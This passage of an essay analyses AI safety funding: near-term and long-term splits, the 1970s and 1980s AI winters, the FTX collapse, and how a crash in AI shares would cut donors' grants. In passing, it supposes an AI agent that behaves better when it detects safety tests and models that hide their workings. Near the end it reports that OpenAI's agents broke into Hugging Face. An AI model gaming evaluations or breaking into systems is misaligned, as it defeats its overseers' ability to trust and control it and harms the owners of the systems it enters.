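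This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming stories make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the result as showing that the distraction claim is false, because the participants read five headlines once, while critics worry about years of coverage. Hoes herself was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

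We also can't infer much about funding from this result. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but money a foundation spends on one is not available for the other. Most of these grants are also decided by a small number of donors and foundation boards, who have usually studied the subject for much longer than participants who read five headlines. Even if public concern stayed the same, one billionaire who changed his mind could move more money than all ten Humanity AI foundations together.

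Public opinion might still affect funding through governments, and attention to present harms may help the long-term cause in this way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. They found that people were more concerned about AI when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. A long-term safety group that acted on this finding would spend some of its campaign money drawing attention to present harms.

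### One field or two

So far we have assumed that we can tell which field a grant belongs to. Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix four separate choices and make people misread one another. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men really disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything.

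The split can also leave some research without a funder, even when neither field has crowded it out. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that the split had led researchers to neglect medium-term effects, such as what AI will do to particular industries in five to ten years. Work on the very long-run effects of today's algorithms could also go unfunded. A foundation focused on present harms may find it too speculative, and a long-term funder may reject it because it isn't about advanced AI.

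Bristow and colleagues found that the two sides agree on more than their public quarrels suggest. Both think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, want stronger regulation, and fear that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo later. They differ most over how likely it is that people will lose control of AI. This also affects their views on funding, because people who think the chance is negligible will see any money spent on the problem as wasted, wherever it came from.

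Interpretability is the clearest case of research needed for both present harms and long-term risks. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, and the application form doesn't ask about race. A researcher finds a pattern of activity inside the network that closely tracks applicants' race, perhaps because the network has picked it up from their addresses. If she suppresses the pattern and the decisions change, she has evidence of discrimination. Another researcher could use the same method on an advanced AI agent to look for a pattern that distinguishes safety tests from ordinary use. If suppressing it makes the agent behave worse in tests, the earlier good results were misleading.

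Funders concerned with present harms and funders concerned with long-term risks already support interpretability research. It was among the foundations' 2023 priorities, and it is a priority for AI Forge and several donors focused on long-term risks. In 2018, Krakovna named interpretability and inputs designed to fool a model as problems that matter both now and later. A grant for interpretability could be counted as funding for work on either present harms or long-term risks.

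Work on present harms and long-term safety research have partly different needs, though. A rejected borrower needs an explanation that a court will accept, while long-term safety research needs a method that still works on far larger models, including any that have learned to hide what they are doing. Krakovna advised working on current systems while keeping those larger models in mind, but a foundation that cares only about lending has no reason to pay for the extra tests this would require.

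The two kinds of funder could share the cost. Suppose the method takes $400,000 to develop and another $200,000 to test on much larger models. If a present-harms foundation and a long-term donor work separately, both pay for development and the donor also pays for the extra tests, for a total of $1 million. If the foundation pays for development and the donor pays only for the extra tests, the total is $600,000. Sharing the cost this way would require them to know about each other's grants, and according to Bristow and colleagues, the two communities have often had little real contact.

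## What happens to safety funding when AI investment falls

Most funding for AI safety has come during a boom, so nobody has seen how a crash in AI investment would affect it. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates two severe falls in AI funding and interest to 1974–80 and 1987–93. Hardly anybody funded research on the safety of superintelligence then, but those winters show which projects tend to lose funding first and how long it can take to recover.

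### What the AI winters did to research money

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation. Programs at the time could prove theorems in logic but were nowhere near doing most people's jobs.

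Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to survey AI research. In 1973 he reported that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". According to National Academies Press' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill had no expertise in AI and credited its successes to older disciplines. The council still cut its support sharply. Britain did not launch Alvey, a large new computing programme, until 1983. Nilsson (2010) counts Alvey among the effects of a rival Japanese project in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, so fear of foreign competition seems to have helped restore British AI funding.

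In the United States, pressure on AI funding began earlier, for reasons that had little to do with AI. DARPA supplied most of the country's AI money, and in 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress restricted military research to work with a "direct and apparent" military use. DARPA's managers began asking AI researchers for interim reports and tangible results. After Lighthill's report, the agency reviewed its own AI programme and moved money from robotics to work with a definite military purpose. This hurt SRI, a Californian institute that had committed heavily to robots.

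Accounts differ on how much money American researchers lost. *AI winter* lists DARPA cutbacks across academic AI research in 1973–74, but according to the National Academies Press account, funding for the three main centres, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, hardly fell. Both could be right if weaker groups bore most of the cuts. At the main centres, the winter seems to have changed what researchers had to promise more than how much money they received.

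One DARPA project shows how a field can lose funding even when its research is going fairly well. In 1971 the agency began spending $3 million a year on computer programs that could understand continuous speech, and planned a second five-year stage. The best program, HARPY, came close to the original targets and may have beaten them, but nobody had fully settled in advance how to test it. Some DARPA managers decided the project had failed, and the agency cancelled the second stage. Two decades later, the leading commercial dictation program used methods that began in that project. Safety research could face a similar problem if AI investment crashes, because funders have no agreed test of whether the research has made a future system safer.

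The second boom came from expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, for example to diagnose blood infections. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) describes soaring attendance at AI conferences, a rush of new companies and unrealistic expectations by the mid-1980s. DARPA added to the boom with its Strategic Computing Program, which it announced in 1983 and expected to cost $1 billion over ten years. The table shows what the American government spent on AI research in those years, in millions of dollars.

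| Year | Basic research | Applied research | Total | Applied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 | 58% |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 94 | 157.1 | 60% |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252 | 68% |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257 | 67% |
| 1988 | 86 | 188 | 274 | 69% |

Funding for basic research almost doubled over the period, but its share of the total fell from 42% to 31%. People could cite the increase as evidence that hype helps long-term research, or the falling share as evidence that it hurts.

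By then, commercial AI was already failing. Several companies sold computers designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language, but their market collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose workstations improved. Expert systems were also brittle, since a small change in what specialists knew or did could make one obsolete. Contractors struggled to meet DARPA's milestones, and in 1988 the Strategic Computing programme cancelled new spending on AI. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell 37%, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

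Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, blamed the 1980s winter on a combination of causes, which Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises:

- American cuts in the 1970s took five to ten years to have their full effect, because researchers could finish projects that funders had already approved.
- AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were working in industry, and turned to topics where they had made less progress.
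- Computers became so cheap that the groups that had owned the best machines lost their advantage.

The table shows federal spending more than doubling just before the winter, which is hard to reconcile with a delayed effect from the earlier cuts. Those cuts could still have mattered if they left the field short of new ideas when expert systems reached their limits. A crash would probably also take time to affect safety research, because some of the largest grants run for two or three years. Safety groups could appear well funded for a year or more after a crash and then run out of money at the same time.

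### Narrow goals and the fear of another winter

During the boom of the 1980s, investors would back almost any product with "AI" in its description. By 1994 companies were hiding their use of it, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*. In 2005 the same magazine's *AI By Any Other Name* described vendors who had turned to practical uses, such as detecting credit-card fraud, and still avoided the label. AI kept earning money in these years, but customers often didn't know they were buying it.

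Researchers had also lowered their aims. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson recalled that the field had set out to build programs with people's general ability to solve problems. It had since moved to what he called performance programs, which were highly skilled in one narrow area. He did not accept this as the field's final goal. He thought researchers were about to return to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

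Today's AI agents do something similar when they search the web or run a calculation in another program. But ChatGPT appeared 27 years after Nilsson's article, so anyone who had raised money in 1995 by promising a quick return to general AI would have disappointed their backers.

Nilsson later insisted that AI researchers "weren't disheartened at all" by the lack of funds and kept working, according to Singularity Weblog's *AI is So Hot, We’ve Forgotten All About the AI Winter*. He stayed in the field, though, and people who left might remember it differently.

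The AI winters made many computer scientists wary of talk of superintelligence. Some thought it unlikely, because even ordinary general intelligence had proved much harder than the field's founders expected. Others worried that a new round of grand promises would fail and that useful, modest AI would lose its funding as a result. A researcher with that worry has a reason to dismiss superintelligence in public, even if privately unsure about it.

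Researchers' concern for the reputation of AI could easily reduce funding for long-term safety. A foundation considering a grant will probably ask a respected AI researcher whether the danger is real, and that concern may influence the answer. It is hard to say how often this has happened. A researcher who calls superintelligence a fantasy may be protecting a budget, giving an honest opinion, or both, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

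By 2018 there was already good reason to doubt that this motive still mattered much. The boom rested largely on what AI could actually do, so the field hardly needed defending, and AI researchers had no trouble finding jobs. The people most likely to worry were old enough to remember an earlier bust. Companies had a separate reason to play down the danger, which was to avoid regulation, and that reason gets stronger as AI becomes more profitable.

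After another crash, AI researchers would probably need to persuade funders again that their work was sensible. They could do so by blaming the failed promises on people who talked about superintelligence. Safety groups would then be asking for money just when the experts whom donors consult had the most reason to avoid being associated with them.

### Safety research when AI was out of fashion

MIRI, the oldest organisation devoted to the safety of superintelligence, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, only a few years after the second AI winter. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, but within a few years he shifted its focus to the dangers. Later donors included Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn.

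These people were convinced by an argument about the distant future. They cannot have been following a fashion for AI, because there was hardly any. But Thiel and Tallinn could afford to act on the argument because they had made fortunes from internet companies. So even before the AI boom, safety research depended on money from technology booms, though it did not need AI itself to be popular.

The history also shows that a handful of believers could pay for very little research. In 2014, fourteen years after the institute began, the whole field spent about $1.75 million. At $250,000 per researcher-year, that would employ seven people today, compared with about 1,100 people who worked on safety in 2025. Long-term safety research can survive without hype, but nothing in its early history suggests that it could stay near its present size.

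### The collapse of FTX

The closest thing to a test came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed. Kahn (2022) reported in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* that FTX's charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had pledged $160 million since opening that year, much of it for AI safety, and had talked of giving up to $1 billion a year. The fund's leaders then resigned together and said they did not expect it to honour most of its grants.

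McAleese estimates that the fund's AI safety grants came to $32 million, a fifth of the $160 million. If the fund had gone on to give $1 billion a year and spent a fifth of it on AI safety, the field would have received $200 million a year, two and a half times what its three main funders gave in 2023. Safety groups therefore lost much more in expected money than they had ever received. Any group that had hired people or signed a lease because it expected this money was in trouble, and a group that had already spent its grant might be asked to pay it back.

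No other donor seems to have replaced the FTX money quickly. Recorded technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy, the obvious candidate, fell by almost a third in 2023. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was probably poorer, since Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022. The British government announced its £100 million about five months after FTX collapsed, but that money was for a new taskforce and did not help groups that had lost FTX grants.

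Coefficient Giving's commitments had reached $168 million by 2024, although that figure covers more kinds of work than the earlier ones. On this evidence, the field as a whole took one to two years to make up the loss. A group with six months of savings could have closed before then, and the new money did not necessarily go to the people who had lost funding.

An AI crash would wipe out a smaller share of donors' money than the FTX collapse did. FTX's money vanished within days because of fraud, whereas a donor whose shares fall by 60% still has the other 40%. But the timing would be worse, because donors would lose money while ministers, journalists and students were losing interest in AI. FTX, by contrast, failed just before ChatGPT made AI far more popular.

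Kahn also worried about the damage to effective altruism, which had inspired Bankman-Fried's giving and many safety researchers. He thought the scandal might discourage talented students from entering AI safety. Any such effect did not stop the field from growing, as the number of full-time safety staff nearly tripled over the next three years. ChatGPT may have attracted more people than the scandal discouraged.

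### From share prices to grants

Large falls in AI shares are common. Nvidia's share price more than halved in 2018 and fell by about 60% in 2022, the year before demand for its chips surged. In 2024, option prices implied about a 15% chance that Nvidia's shares would halve again within a year.

This could happen even if AI kept improving. When Anthropic listed, investors paid about $43 for every dollar of its yearly revenue. If they decided to pay only $17, the shares would fall by 60% even if customers were spending as much as before. A year of merely good growth, a recession or higher interest rates could be enough to change their minds.

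For a donor, the loss from a fall in AI shares is the fraction of their wealth in those shares multiplied by the size of the fall. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, of which 70% is in AI shares, and the shares fall by 60%:

0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42

The donor loses 42% of the fortune if everything else they own keeps its value, but other shares and cryptocurrencies often fall at the same time. In this example, the donor also gives away 5% of the fortune each year and has already promised $25 million a year to existing grantees.

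| | Before the crash | Only AI shares fall | Other assets also fall by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 700 | 280 | 280 |
| Other assets | 300 | 300 | 240 |
| Total wealth | 1,000 | 580 | 520 |
| Yearly grants at 5% | 50 | 29 | 26 |
| Left for new grants | 25 | 4 | 1 |

If a donor with $1 billion gives away 5% a year and has already committed half of that, a 42% loss of wealth cuts the money for new grants by 84%, from $25 million to $4 million, because existing commitments are paid first. New organisations and unusual ideas would suffer most, while established groups might notice little until their grants came up for renewal. The donor could avoid this by giving away more than 5% for a few years, but may be reluctant to do so after losing $420 million.

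Today's safety funders are less exposed than this donor in one important way, because neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn owes his first fortune to AI. Both would lose money in a crash, especially if other technology shares fell too, but they would still be very rich. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the safety funding expected for 2026. If it halved its grants and everyone else carried on as planned, the 2026 total would fall by 27%.

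The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, holds almost all its wealth in one AI company. But it gives away such a small share that a crash need not affect its grants. If its stake fell from $200 billion to $80 billion, the $250 million that Manifund expects it to give to safety would still be only 0.3% of what was left. The main limit on its giving for now is its small staff, who could do the same work after a crash.

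The new money from Anthropic is the most exposed. A 60% fall in the company's value would reduce the founders' $112 billion pledge to about $45 billion. If 5% of the pledge went to safety over ten years, the yearly amount would drop from $560 million to $224 million. The founders could also withdraw the pledge. A crash in early 2027, before most insiders can sell, would mostly destroy money that safety groups were hoping for but did not yet have. The same crash in 2030 could be much more harmful, because by then the groups might have used the money to hire hundreds of people.

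Donors who hold AI shares could protect their grantees by selling now and buying steadier assets. Some deliberately keep the shares, a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares should rise, and the donor will have more to spend when safety work is most urgent. If AI stalls, the donor will have less money, but the danger will also be further away. This reasoning holds when share prices track AI progress, but prices can also collapse while AI keeps improving, leaving the donor with less money and no extra time. Critics also compare the practice to a climate donor investing in oil companies.

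### Could a crash do more good than harm?

A crash would probably delay advanced AI, because companies would have less money for chips and some start-ups would fail. Progress could also slow without a crash. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, has pointed out that the largest training run cost perhaps $3–5 million in 2020 and that this figure grew roughly 300-fold in five years. Another increase of that size would bring the cost of one run to about $500 billion in 2030, which he thinks technology companies could not afford. If AI has not transformed the economy by then, he expects something like an AI winter.

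More time is valuable to safety researchers, but only if they can afford to use it. Suppose they would otherwise have had five years at full funding before dangerous systems arrived. A crash delays those systems by two years and cuts safety funding by 42% for the whole period. Researchers then have seven years at 58% of the old level:

7 × 0.58 = 4.1 years' worth of full funding

Safety researchers have lost out, despite the delay. If funding recovers after two years, they have (2 × 0.58) + 5 = 6.2 years' worth, and the crash has helped them. The effect therefore depends heavily on how quickly donors return. Donors took one to two years to return after FTX collapsed, while British AI researchers waited about ten years after the Lighthill report. The calculation also treats money and time as interchangeable, which fits poorly with theoretical work that needs years of thought and very little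 equipment.

A crash in AI investment could reduce safety funding but raise it relative to AI spending. If AI capital spending halved and safety grants fell by a third, grants would rise from 0.25% of capital spending to 0.33%. A donor who mainly fears that safety work cannot keep up with AI development might welcome the higher ratio.

Compute would also be cheaper for safety groups. The group with a $20 million budget and a cost of $375,000 per researcher-year could employ 53 researchers at the height of the boom. If the crash cut its budget by a fifth and halved the price of compute, it could still employ 51. But capability researchers could buy the same cheap chips. A campaigner for restrictions on AI, discussing their 2025 post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, worried that researchers who no longer had to produce chatbots for investors would use the chips to invent more efficient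 kinds of AI.

The same campaigner nevertheless saw a crash as the best chance to restrain AI companies. Executives would be short of money and busy saving their businesses. Journalists would turn on companies they had admired, and the public would be angry about the waste. Artists, privacy campaigners, religious groups and others who already dislike AI could then press together for lasting restrictions. According to the post, safety organisations are badly placed to lead such a campaign because they have spent their effort advising companies and governments and have little experience of building broad coalitions.

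Readers of the post doubted that the companies would be so weak. Google has other sources of income, and a richer company could buy a failing laboratory and keep its researchers. The laboratories could also quickly cut their spending on training and keep selling their existing models. Later events support these doubts in Anthropic's case. The post assumed that the company was losing more than $5 billion a year, but by the first half of 2026 revenue from customers covered nearly all its operating costs, and its listing then raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic would be much better prepared for a crash in 2027 than it would have been for one in 2025.

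Even if the campaigner is right about the politics, safety researchers might not gain much funding. The post itself predicts that people will ridicule warnings about powerful AI when disappointment with the technology is greatest. A government could respond to public anger with strict laws on copyright, energy use and privacy, and spend nothing on controlling superintelligence.

### When predictions fail

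People who warn about AI can lose credibility in a crash even if they never said when superintelligence would arrive. An investor who has lost money on AI may group them with the executives who promised superintelligence, since both said the technology was about to change everything. Donors and officials may then be embarrassed to support those who gave the warnings. Groups that lose grants would have to cut projects, and low morale could lead to public quarrels and more bad publicity.

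Some people in the field began to worry about this in 2023, when extinction from AI was front-page news. They imagined a 2028 in which AI had brought many benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the politicians who had taken the warnings seriously looked foolish. If dangerous systems then arrived in the 2030s, safety researchers would most need those politicians' help just after losing their trust. The people who raised this worry mainly advised saying plainly that nobody knows when such systems will come and that it could easily take more than a decade.

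Others thought the worry was exaggerated because AI would keep doing impressive things and people would not forget about it. They are probably right about public interest in AI, but less clearly right about public concern for safety. People who use helpful, well-behaved AI products every day for years may conclude that the technology is harmless.

A mild version of this happened in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's chief executive had praised GPT-5 extravagantly, but it disappointed many users in August, and talk of an AI bubble spread. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Both treated a disappointing product as evidence against a warning about much more capable systems.

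*The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an *MIT Technology Review* article, is based on interviews with 20 people who work on AI safety and governance. Most now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and none of the well-known figures had given up the cause. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Stuart Russell said his case had never depended on AGI being close. Several were more upset about politics than about the technology, and Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse.

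People who have built careers on AI safety can be expected to say that it still matters, so the interviews are weak evidence of what donors or ministers would do. Funding is better evidence, and it did not fall. Coefficient Giving planned to give more in 2026, and safety grants roughly tripled that year. In June 2026, the administration whose advisers had dismissed the warnings launched AI Forge, with grants for interpretability and control. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made it much harder to argue that worries about losing control of AI were out of date.

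The doubts of 2025 lasted only a few months, though, and investors kept spending throughout. A real winter would last for years, and whether donors kept giving would depend on why they had started. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the magazine that AGI would deserve a lot of people's attention even if it were 30 years away. A donor who agrees with her has little reason to stop when AI shares fall, and MIRI's early backers gave for much the same reason. A donor who began giving in 2026 because superintelligence seemed only a few years away might well stop if it came to seem more distant.
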